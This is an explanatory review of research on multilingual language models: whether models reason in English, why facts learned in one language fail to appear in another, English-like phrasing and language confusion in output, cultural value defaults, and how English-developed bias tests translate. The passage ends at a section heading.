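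Four large models each scored between 71% and 73% with random sampling turned off. Translation was the most used tool on all five public benchmarks. About 99% of the characters in the models' reasoning were plain Latin, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil.

The team then removed the translation tool from four models. Before any correction for length, the scores showed behaviour becoming more alike across languages, but shorter sequences score higher automatically. After the correction, agreement fell on most benchmarks for three of the models. Both versions of the correction showed an overall fall only for Gemma 3, so the evidence that these agents depend on the tool is mixed.

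Requiring translation as the first step produced a clearer pattern. The researchers predicted that it would help most where a model had seldom translated first, and wrote down their predictions for two of the four models in advance. Agreement between the Hindi and English runs rose on five of six benchmarks for the two models that had translated least, and on three and two for the others. Greater agreement does not mean that the Hindi answers were better, and the agents' tool calls were never carried out.

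Finally, the team told two models to reason in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma 3 did so in 0.79% of runs, and Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, in 0.08%. Because the models almost never complied, the experiment could not show whether reasoning in another language changes what an agent does.

Models can be steered or trained to reason in other languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started the reasoning with a short phrase in the target language, which reliably kept their models in that language. *ExpLang* (2026) describes training that makes models use the requested language almost every time.

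### Should a model reason in the user's language?

The main drawback of restricting a model to the user's language is lower accuracy. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites several studies in which the restriction lowered scores on hard reasoning tasks, most of all in low-resource languages. The token premium is another drawback, and it grows with the length of the reasoning.

One of those studies also found that models did better on culturally grounded tasks when they reasoned in the user's language. Reasoning in that language also lets users check the steps. A Ukrainian pupil who gets a wrong answer from a maths tutor can look for the mistake only if the steps are in a language the pupil reads.

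However, a model's written steps do not fully record its calculation. Liu and colleagues cut models' reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately. With no written steps, the largest model solved about a fifth of school maths problems in English, French and Chinese. Correct early answers were rarer in Swahili and mostly disappeared on competition problems. Under the lens, the right answer developed in a similar way in all languages, and this resembled the pattern for English. The resemblance is correlational, but it means that reasoning written in French may not reveal a separate French way of solving the problem.

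For a maths problem, working in English is mostly a matter of efficiency, since the answer is the same in every language and the model has had more practice in English. It becomes a language bias when it loses part of the meaning, adds burdens that English speakers do not face or leaves users unable to check the result. It is less clear whether the hidden lean towards English does similar harm. Wendler et al. and Dumas et al. both suggest that it could spread Western assumptions, but neither tested this.

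*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes a compromise, which is to let the model reason without restriction and then summarise its plan in the user's language. The summary would have to include how the model understood the question, because otherwise the user could not tell if the model had mistranslated it.

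## Why do facts learned in one language often fail to appear in another?

A model often can't use a fact it learned from German text to answer a question in Hindi, though it should be able to if its middle layers represent concepts in a form that languages share. For example, many Germans know that Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. A large model can probably name him when asked in German, but it may name somebody else when asked in Hindi.

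### Questions from a single Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models in twelve languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of those languages. The team sampled 100 such articles per language and used Gemini to write a question from the opening of each. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added missing context, such as specifying that a Hebrew question about "Survivor" meant the Israeli version. The team kept 384 questions and translated each into the other eleven languages. Models had to answer from memory.

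The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the language being tested. The transfer score leaves out questions that the model got wrong in the original language. If a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions in German, the original language, and 39 of those 60 in Hindi, its overall success is 39% and its transfer score is 65%.

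Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 1.6% and 8.7% overall. Newer models do better, but a higher transfer score does not always mean that facts carry over more easily. Bajpai and colleagues found that the transfer score was 53.5 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS model with 20 billion parameters and 61 for the one with 120 billion, but a measure that adjusts for better recall in the original language was about 82 out of 100 for both.

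Transfer also varied a lot between languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over all the facts it knew from German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated but share the Latin alphabet. (German contributed only 16 questions, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks.)

Goldman and colleagues assume that if a language's Wikipedia has no article on a topic, models were trained on little text about it in that language. Nobody can check this for a commercial model. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) instead controls the training text, removing every Persian mention of certain people and things. A model trained on the remaining text could still answer some questions about them in Persian using what it had learned in English, but most of that knowledge did not carry over.

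A model can answer a question correctly in two languages without sharing knowledge between them. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites studies in which models gave consistent answers across languages because they had stored the same fact twice.

### Counting exposures to invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts so that they would know exactly how often each one appeared in a model's training text in each language. One example is "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." They used a language model to restate each fact in hundreds of short texts, such as advertisements and forum replies, in English, Arabic and Russian. They then added these texts to the training data for new models. Each model's data was half English and half Arabic or Russian.

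They divided the facts into 16 groups. A group might appear 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other language. After pretraining, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages. The team then fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = α + β_native × N_native + β_foreign × N_foreign

N_native is the number of times the fact appeared in the language of the question, and N_foreign is the number of times it appeared in the other language. Each β is the accuracy gained per exposure, and α is a constant. The score compares the two gains:

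CL_eq = 100 × (β_foreign ÷ β_native)

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% means that doing so doesn't help at all.

In one English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, 100 exposures to a fact in English raised accuracy on English questions by 4.9 percentage points (β_native = 0.00049), while 100 exposures in Arabic raised it by 0.03 points (β_foreign = 0.00000312). CL_eq, which expresses β_foreign as a percentage of β_native, was 0.64%, so 1,000 exposures in Arabic raised accuracy about as much as six in English.

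Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic. These scores are all low, but the differences between them may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%.

Learning Arabic made the small model slightly better at English but did not give it access to the Arabic facts. Its English perplexity was 20.51 after training on the English half of the text alone and 19.53 after training on both halves.

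Two common ways of bringing languages closer hardly helped. Replacing random words with their translations during pretraining gave at most 2.2%, and training the model to represent matching passages with similar hidden states gave at most 2.5%.

### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these differences could block transfer. Gaber and colleagues removed them all by training models on two copies of English, much as K and colleagues had done with Fake-English. The copies differed only in their token numbers. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a word that was token 500 in the first copy became token 66,036 in the second.

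CL_eq was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which the team treats as zero. It was still about zero (−0.1%) when both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts. The model arranged the vectors of the two copies in much the same shape, but the vectors for a word and its counterpart in the other copy were in unrelated places.

The team then forced each pair of twins to share part of their vectors.

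| Share of each vector tied to its twin | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

Starting the twins with identical vectors but letting the vectors change during training gave 78.6%, because they diverged. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text, gave 59.9%.

These results seem to contradict K and colleagues, who found that multilingual BERT hardly needed shared tokens to carry a task from one language to another. This is probably because tasks and facts transfer differently. A model can learn that two languages combine words in similar ways without linking the name "Arqous" to its counterpart in the other language. Real multilingual text also contains numbers, names and translated passages that could link two languages, whereas the copies of English had no tokens in common. The experiment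 shows that separate tokens are enough to stop facts learned in one language from appearing in another, but it doesn't show that they are the only cause in commercial models.

### Translating word by word

If separate tokens are the problem, one remedy is to use the same tokens for both languages. Gaber and colleagues rewrote the Arabic text with English words, keeping the Arabic word order. The Arabic for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". They used a dictionary of about 11 million Arabic word forms and spelled out any missing words in Latin letters. Where several Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number, as in "dog1", so that a program could turn the text back into Arabic and users would see only ordinary Arabic.

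| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Word-by-word translation | Shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| English–Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% | not tested |

Shuffling the dictionary, so that Arabic words were matched with random English words, removed most of the benefit. Writing Arabic in Latin letters alone produced a change of −0.3%. Shared tokens therefore help only if they mean the same thing in both languages.

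Most of the gap remained even with the correct dictionary. Tying half of each vector gave 82.7% for the copies of English but only 1.7% for English and rewritten Arabic, so natural languages must differ in some other way that matters. Rewritten Arabic also takes about 30% more tokens, and the model cannot distinguish it from English, so somebody has to choose the output language in advance. Giving Arabic its own tokens, with vectors 99% tied to the English ones, should solve that problem, and this version still scored 10.5%. Nobody has tried the method with more than two languages at once.

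These scores depend heavily on the choice to fit a straight line. Accuracy rises quickly over the first 300 exposures and levels off at around 1,000. Gaber and colleagues found that a curve of that shape matched the data better, but it lowered the English–Arabic score with word-by-word translation from 12.6% to 0.49%, compared with 0.15% for ordinary text. This means 1,000 foreign exposures have the same effect as 126 native ones on the straight line, but only about five on the curve. The team prefers the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes each one hard to interpret. Both versions mostly rank the methods in the same order, so the ranking is much more reliable than the percentages.

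### Scripts and names

English, Arabic and Russian use different scripts, so those experiments don't show how well facts transfer between languages that share a script. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, a similar test in 31 languages, to test five large models that write out their reasoning. Their regression controlled for the model, the difficulty of the questions from each source language, and how well the model could read the question's language.

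With those factors accounted for, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. A shared language family made no significant difference, nor did asking in the original language rather than another language with the same script.

One likely reason is that names are spelled differently across scripts. A Spanish name usually looks the same in Indonesian, but a Japanese or Arabic writer has to respell it, and sometimes several spellings are possible. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues started the models' reasoning with the key name from the question in its original spelling. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions where the two languages use different scripts and stayed at 32.7% on the rest.

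Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found a much larger effect with Gemini 2.0 models. Putting the names in their original form into the translated question closed 60–70% of the gap on ECLeKTic. But an unfamiliar spelling does not always cause errors. Gemini answered correctly in almost every language when asked which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a place that web pages mention only in Hindi, English and Korean.

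Bandarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how translators might have respelled a name. They conclude that developers could close much of the gap with little training, but the smaller Qwen3 model improved only from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. The regression may also overstate the barrier, because translators are more likely to choose an odd spelling when they change scripts, and an odd spelling makes the question itself harder.

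### Missing facts or uncertain answers

A wrong answer in Hebrew could mean that the model has no access to the fact in Hebrew, or that it has access but is unsure. Piratla and colleagues tested these explanations with questions such as when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew. The wrong answers should be guesses from almost any period if the fact is inaccessible, but should scatter around 1992 if the model is only unsure. At the default setting, the model's answers averaged 1991.7 with a spread of about eight years, which is more consistent with the model being unsure.

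Piratla and colleagues distinguish unbiased error, where a model's answers scatter around the right one, from biased error, where they consistently lean towards something else. Averaging many answers cancels out only the unbiased error. When they asked each question ten times and combined the answers, the differences between languages shrank steadily. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions. The gap between languages almost disappeared where a model was very confident in the original language.

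Their account suggests putting several translations of the question into the prompt, which requires no training. With five added translations, the share of questions that models got right in both languages rose from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The translations came from the dataset, where people had already checked them, so an ordinary user would probably gain less. Asking models to translate the question into English first helped only three of the five.

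The 90% figure deserves some caution. The team counted an error as unbiased if the averaged answers in two languages were about as similar, on a numerical measure of meaning, as two correct answers would be, which is a loose standard for a fact. A model could also guess a year near 1992 just by knowing roughly when organisations of this kind were founded.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

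According to all three studies, much of the failure comes from difficulty linking different written forms of the same thing, especially names. Their findings on script are also compatible. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help by itself, but languages that already share a script often spell names and related words alike, so the matching tokens also have matching meanings.

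Studies disagree about how much knowledge transfers between languages. Gaber and colleagues found almost no sharing, while Piratla and colleagues think the knowledge is usually accessible but the model has low confidence in it. Part of the difference comes from the models. Gaber and colleagues tested fairly small ones straight after pretraining, on facts that appeared at most about 1,000 times in each language. Commercial models are far larger, go through further training, and have a great deal of translated text in their training data.

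The two findings may describe the same thing. If a foreign exposure is worth 0.9% of a native one, a fact that appears 100,000 times in German would count as about 900 exposures in Hindi. That could be enough for a model's answers to fall near the right one without consistently matching it. This is speculation, since the 0.9% figure is uncertain and may not hold for facts repeated that often. Researchers could test it by running each question through Gaber and colleagues' models many times and checking whether the wrong answers scatter around the right one.

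Where developers should focus depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is only model uncertainty, developers can improve models after pretraining or when the models answer a question. Gaber and colleagues object that this is too late to recover the capacity a model has already used to learn the same fact twice.

### Training a finished model to be consistent

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four ways of improving a model after pretraining. Their dataset has 58,807 facts from Wikidata, a public database, as multiple-choice questions in twelve languages. They trained OLMo 2, which is mainly English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters.

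Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answers in each language. DCO trains it to give matching options similar probabilities in different languages. CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for its answers in other languages. The team's version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the model is right in all twelve languages. The table shows changes in percentage points. "All twelve" is the share of facts the model got right in every language, and "open answers" is accuracy on a separate test without answer options.

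| Method | OLMo 2, all twelve | OLMo 2, open answers | Qwen 2.5, all twelve | Qwen 2.5, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | +8.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

DCO made the models most consistent across languages on multiple-choice questions, but it did not make Qwen better at answering without options. For open answers, CM-Align worked best in OLMo, where English is a strong guide, and GRPO worked best in Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo's accuracy in high-resource languages by 4.1 points without making it more consistent, so OLMo probably learned the question format more than it learned to share facts across languages.

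Before this training, von Rad and colleagues also tried continued pretraining on parallel text, which seems an obvious way to link languages. This late addition was small, at 235.5 million tokens, and it lowered accuracy on open answers by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen.

### What search tools change

Most of the problem goes away when the prompt contains the fact. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overall success of 34.5% on ECLeKTic when answering from memory. Goldman and colleagues raised that to 41.4% by naming the language the fact came from, and to 47.4% by also giving the article's title. When they provided the article's text in its original language, the model reached 94.3%. A model with a search tool can therefore often answer a question in Hindi from a German page, if the tool finds that page.

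Questions that require information from two documents are harder. One question in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) asks which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell" held. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another says that she was chief of protocol. On English questions, Gemma 3 scored 56.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers when both documents were in English. It scored 55.5 when only the first document was in another language, and 48.6 when only the second document, which contains the answer, was in another language.

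Gemma did not always work through the two steps in order. When Chinese questions came with at least one document in another language, it failed the first step on its own in 33% of the cases where its final answer was right. It apparently used the first document without being able to state the name it had taken from it. In other cases, it got both steps right separately but the final answer wrong. These cases made up at most 18% of wrong final answers when the questions and documents were all in Chinese, and at most 11% when the languages were mixed, so failing to combine the steps is not mainly a cross-lingual problem.

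Search results can also contradict each other. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected recent facts that appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English one. They gave eight models both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. The larger commercial models found the fact about equally often in both languages. Three small open models found it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English.

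The team then altered the English articles so that they contradicted the originals. The models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question, so a Korean speaker and an English speaker could get different answers from the same two articles. Fine-tuning reduced this preference by up to 61.5%. Until developers build such training into their products, someone asking in English about a Korean company can tell the model to search in Korean as well and to point out any disagreement between the sources.

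## How does English show in what models write in other languages?

A model writing in French can get a fact right but word it in a way no French speaker would. English can influence a model's grammar and phrasing, the language it answers in, and the values its advice reflects.

### Borrowed constructions

French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". The word-for-word copy of the English, "Je joue le violoncelle", contains only French words but is wrong. Linguists call a literal borrowing like this a calque. In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models prefer calques to the natural wording.

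Their benchmark, CALQUE, has 5,583 pairs of sentences in English and six other languages. The sentences are about parts of the body, everyday activities, and things people see, hear, smell, taste or feel. Each pair contrasts a natural sentence with one that copies a construction from another language. Some of the unnatural sentences copy English, and others are English sentences that copy another language, such as "I play of the cello", which follows the French construction instead of the natural "I play the cello". The team kept only pairs in which a native speaker preferred the natural version.

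To compare the two sentences, the team calculated a score called SLOR for each:

SLOR = (log p − log p_unigram) ÷ number of tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives the whole sentence, and p_unigram is the probability based only on how common each token is. Subtracting log p_unigram keeps a rare word such as "violoncelle" from counting against a sentence, and dividing by the number of tokens adjusts for length. If a sentence has five tokens, a log p of −20 and a log p_unigram of −45, its score is (−20 + 45) ÷ 5 = 5. A model fails a pair if the borrowed version gets the higher score. A model that chose at random would fail half the time.

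The team tested 28 English-centric models, a group in which it includes multilingual ones such as Aya Expanse, and 11 models with a stronger focus on another language. These are some of the failure rates:

| Model (focus) | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion (English-centric) | 5.1% | 18.7% | 37.8% | 36.5% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
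| Aya Expanse, 32 billion (English-centric) | 5.9% | 22.4% | 41.4% | 36.2% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion (English-centric) | 8.8% | 19.9% | 52.5% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 65.7% |
| Swallow, 13 billion (Japanese) | 6.2% | 28.9% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Chinese Llama 2, 13 billion (Chinese) | 4.4% | 24.3% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| Sabiá, 7 billion (Portuguese) | 10.2% | 28.1% | 55.6% | 65.7% | 72.3% | 58.5% |

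Swallow had the lowest failure rate in Japanese of all 39 models, so training on a language can help. It doesn't always, since Chinese Llama 2 did worse in Chinese than the much larger Gemma. Model size made little difference within the four model families analysed.

The best evidence that English has a special influence comes from a test in Japanese. The test paired natural Japanese sentences with versions that borrowed from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese. Models favoured the natural sentence less strongly when the other version borrowed from English than when it borrowed from another language.

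The failure rates exaggerate the contrast with English, because the English pairs are easier. Native speakers had only a weak preference in about 14% of the English pairs, compared with 39% of the pairs in the other six languages. "I play of the cello" is obviously wrong, whereas the Portuguese "Eu lavei meu rosto" (I washed my face) is just less natural than "Eu lavei o rosto" (I washed the face). All 28 English-centric models failed that Portuguese pair. But the models were also less reliable outside English on pairs where speakers had a strong preference, so difficulty explains only part of the contrast. Every model, including those made for Brazil, failed at least half of the Portuguese pairs, which may mean that the English-like versions are already common in Portuguese text.

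CALQUE only had models score ready-made sentences, so it does not measure how often people receive borrowed ones. A model can give a borrowed sentence a fairly high probability and still never write it. The scores also seem unsuitable for some chat models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 failed 6.2% of the English pairs before instruction tuning and 52.8% afterwards, but the tuned model's English is unlikely to be that bad.

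### Accents in generated text

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, asked six open models to describe the subjects of popular Wikipedia articles in English, French and Chinese, then compared their descriptions with the articles. The models' word choice was further from human writing in French and Chinese than in English.

Llama 3.1's Chinese also contained more English-like grammar than human Chinese. A pronoun followed by a passive verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in a sample of human English, 10 times in an equal sample of human Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. In a school essay about a table tennis contest, the model wrote the Chinese for "the winner was announced". The phrase is grammatical, but Chinese writers rarely use it, and it sounds too formal. After Guo and colleagues trained the model to prefer human-written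 Chinese, it wrote instead that the fastest player had won.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested new speeches that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 wrote directly in German. They used a program that distinguishes original European Parliament speeches from human translations with over 99% accuracy. It classified 60% of Gemini's speeches and 38% of Llama's as translations. One sign was that the models used "auch" (also) less often than German speakers do.

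Readers may not notice such differences. A German speaker who judged a small sample of single sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated. Unlike an unusual word, which stands out in one sentence, a shortage of "auch" only shows up over many pages.

The cause is uncertain. The models may use something like English as an internal intermediate step, or they may have learned from translated German text. The program found fewer signs of translation in Greek and Pashto, although models have much less text in those languages. Valentini and colleagues suggest that this may be because less of that text is translated. That would fit the second explanation, but they could not inspect the training data.

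### Answers in the wrong language

A more obvious failure is language confusion, where a model answers in a language the user did not want. Someone who asks a question in Arabic may get an answer entirely in English, an answer with some English lines, or Arabic with a stray English word. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured these errors with two rates:

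line pass rate = answers with no line in the wrong language ÷ all answers

word pass rate = answers with no stray foreign words ÷ answers that pass the line test

The word pass rate can mislead on its own, because a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one in perfect Arabic scores 100%. The team therefore combined the two rates with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower rate and gives this model about 2%.

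For ordinary questions, developers had largely fixed the problem by late 2024. The line pass rate was 46% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 99% for its successor, Llama 3.1. The rate was lower when the instructions were in English and the answer had to be in another language, at 81% for Llama 3.1 and 92% for GPT-4o.

Hard problems can bring the confusion back. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in the language of each maths problem. When a small DeepSeek model moved from school problems in Swahili to harder ones, the share of its answers in Swahili fell from 85% to under 2%. But its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 36%, apparently because it had stopped working in Swahili. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, answered in the requested language even when it reasoned in another.

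Models also sometimes answer in another language when users expect English. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, studied prompts that mix languages, as bilingual people often do. One prompt is an English question about warming up before exercise, with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. Native speakers expected an answer in English, but models often replied in Korean. When English questions contained some Chinese, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time.

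The models in Oh and colleagues' study almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so the difficulty was working out which language the user wanted. They seemed to rely on superficial cues, such as the language of the last word. Training on about 1,000 examples greatly reduced the errors.

Language confusion can also distort tests of knowledge, because exact-match scoring marks a correct answer in another script as wrong. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant foreign-language sentence before factual questions. They recommend counting script switches separately from factual errors.

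### The layers that control the language

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) looked for the model layers responsible for language confusion. They measured language consistency, the share of answers written mainly in the target language, separately from accuracy. On general exam questions written entirely in the target language, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters answered 52% correctly, but only 45% of its answers were in that language. When the instructions were in English, accuracy rose to 61% but consistency fell to 8%.

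The 8% figure probably overstates the problem. Oh and colleagues found that when the instructions and the text were in different languages, people expected summaries of the text and answers to questions about it to be in the language of the instructions, but expected edits and continuations to be in the language of the text. Exam questions are closer to the first kind of task, so an English answer to English instructions may be what the user wants.

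Using the logit lens, Tamo and colleagues found mostly English in Qwen3 until about layer 55, after which the target language became more likely. Hidden states for the same question in different languages were very similar in the middle layers and began to diverge at about the same point. The team therefore fine-tuned only the last two layers, using about 2,000 business questions with worked answers in the language of the question. They tested the model on other subjects:

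| Test of Qwen3 | Before | Last two layers tuned | All layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, English instructions: right language | 8.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Exam questions, English instructions: accuracy | 60.5% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| School maths: right language | 65.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| School maths: accuracy | 66.6% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| Reading, with wrong answers in English: right language | 42.0% | 97.6% | 76.0% |

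On the reading test with misleading English answers, tuning only the last two layers (about 5% of the parameters) worked better than tuning all of them, although the paper's abstract reports over 98% consistency for both methods on every kind of prompt. Accuracy may have improved because the training examples included worked reasoning, rather than because the model had better control of the language.

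The experiment shows that changing the last layers is enough to correct the output language, but earlier layers may determine that language, as Dumas and colleagues' patching experiment suggests. The last layers may mainly produce words in the language already determined.

### Values, languages and countries

An answer in fluent Arabic can still assume American values. Suppose a woman in Riyadh asks whether to accept a job abroad that her parents oppose. A model might treat the decision as hers alone or as the whole family's. To find out why, researchers have to vary the prompt's language and the country it mentions separately.

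*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested a system called JEV with questions about values, asked in English and Arabic. Some prompts told JEV to answer as an American or a Saudi, and others gave no nationality. On a scale where 0 is the average answer of the American personas and 1 is that of the Saudi personas, the answers without a persona fell between −0.26 and 0.13 in 15 of 16 combinations of language and question format. The exception was an Arabic format that asked about an unspecified third person, which scored 0.53.

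Writing in Arabic therefore usually did not move JEV away from the American end, whereas naming a nationality changed its answers. That is good evidence of an American default in one system. However, the system's portrayal of a Saudi may be a stereotype, and choosing answers to survey questions is different from giving advice.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen, 2026) compared a dozen models with survey data from 88 countries. The models clustered near Western, English-speaking countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their people's values. But changing the tone of a prompt could move a model on the map by as much as the distance between two countries. The general lean toward Western, English-speaking countries looks real, but claims that a particular model is closest to, say, Canada are unreliable.

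The language of a prompt can still affect the answer, but not in a consistent direction. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared what models treat as politically neutral across 16 languages and 14 topics. The difference between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. This does not fit a simple account where models adopt each language's own politics, or express English politics in every language. The facts in an answer can also depend on the language of the question, as Ki and colleagues found with conflicting Wikipedia articles.

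The language of a prompt is a poor guide to the writer's culture. Spanish is the main language of both Mexico and Spain, and an Arabic prompt could come from Morocco or Iraq. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked models for advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries, varying the language and the named country separately. It could not vary them separately for Nigeria, where the study language was English. When a Nigerian writes in English, the language doesn't indicate that American assumptions may not apply.

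### Could generated text make languages less varied?

Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in the position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* that generated text may reduce variety within languages. The "tail" is the many words and forms that people rarely use. Language models favour likely wording, so they may use the tail less than people do, and later models may then learn from their output.

Researchers have measured some of these steps. In 2021 experiments, Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that translation systems usually turned the English "president" into the masculine French "président", and the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared from the output. Vanmassenhove also cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on generated text lost rare items first, and a 2025 study in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open questions. Human writing may be changing too.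 After chatbots became public, words such as "delve" suddenly became much more common in medical abstracts, though that evidence is from English.

The prediction that whole languages will become less varied goes well beyond these results. It assumes that generated text will make up a growing share of training data, that developers will not correct for this, and that people will adopt the models' habits in their speech and writing. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that the long-term effect on human language is still unclear, and that some researchers would see more uniform language as more efficient.

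Testing the prediction will require comparing large collections of generated text with the work of many writers, because the loss would not appear in a single text. One generated text can have a richer vocabulary than one person's writing, since the model learned from millions of people. There is some evidence that people can limit the loss. In experiments, invented languages that models developed among themselves were less varied than those humans developed, but the difference shrank when humans and models worked together.

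## Do fairness and safety methods developed in English carry over?

Developers test language models for social bias and train them not to insult people or help with harmful requests. They do most of this work in English. The methods can fail in another language because its grammar is different, its speakers have different prejudices, or the model does not apply what it learned in English to, for example, Swahili.

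One standard bias test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), includes questions that cannot be answered from the text. Anthropic gives an example in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. The two organisers of a book club are 78 and 22, and the question is "Who was forgetful?" The right answer is "unknown", so a model that picks the older one is relying on a stereotype. Opus 5 got all questions of this kind right.

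Other tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "He was timid" and "She was timid". A model shows bias if it tends to give the stereotypical sentence the higher probability.

### Grammar and gender bias

Pairs like these work because English marks gender in very few words. Finnish uses one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so both sentences become "Hän oli arka", leaving nothing to compare. Researchers can use names or the words for "man" and "woman" instead.

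Translating an English bias test into French can introduce grammatical differences between the sentences being compared. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", where the adjective changes along with the noun. A model might then prefer one sentence only because it has seen that form of the adjective more often. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) describes how a French team avoided this by using "parlent à tort et à travers" (talk all over the place), which is the same for women and men. In Icelandic, the masculine noun "hjúkrunarfræðingur" refers to nurses of either sex, so a model's preference for it does not necessarily mean that the model associates nursing with men.

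Corrections for gender bias can break in a similar way. A common one, called projection, finds a direction in a model's word vectors that separates male from female words, then removes it from other words:

new v = v − (v · g) × g

Here v is a word's vector, g is the gender direction (a vector of length 1), and v · g measures how far the word lies along g. If "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8) and the first number represents gender, the correction moves it to (0, 0.8). This suits English, where the word "nurse" can refer to a woman or a man.

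Spanish nouns have grammatical gender even when they refer to things. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023), a survey of early work, gives the examples of "hombre" (man), which is masculine in both meaning and grammar, and "agua" (water), which is feminine only in grammar. A gender direction taken from Spanish words is likely to mix the two kinds of gender. Removing it could weaken a stereotype but also remove information the model needs to choose the right adjective ending for "agua". The survey describes a 2019 method by Zhou and colleagues that separates grammatical gender from gender in meaning before reducing bias.

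### Prejudices missing from English lists

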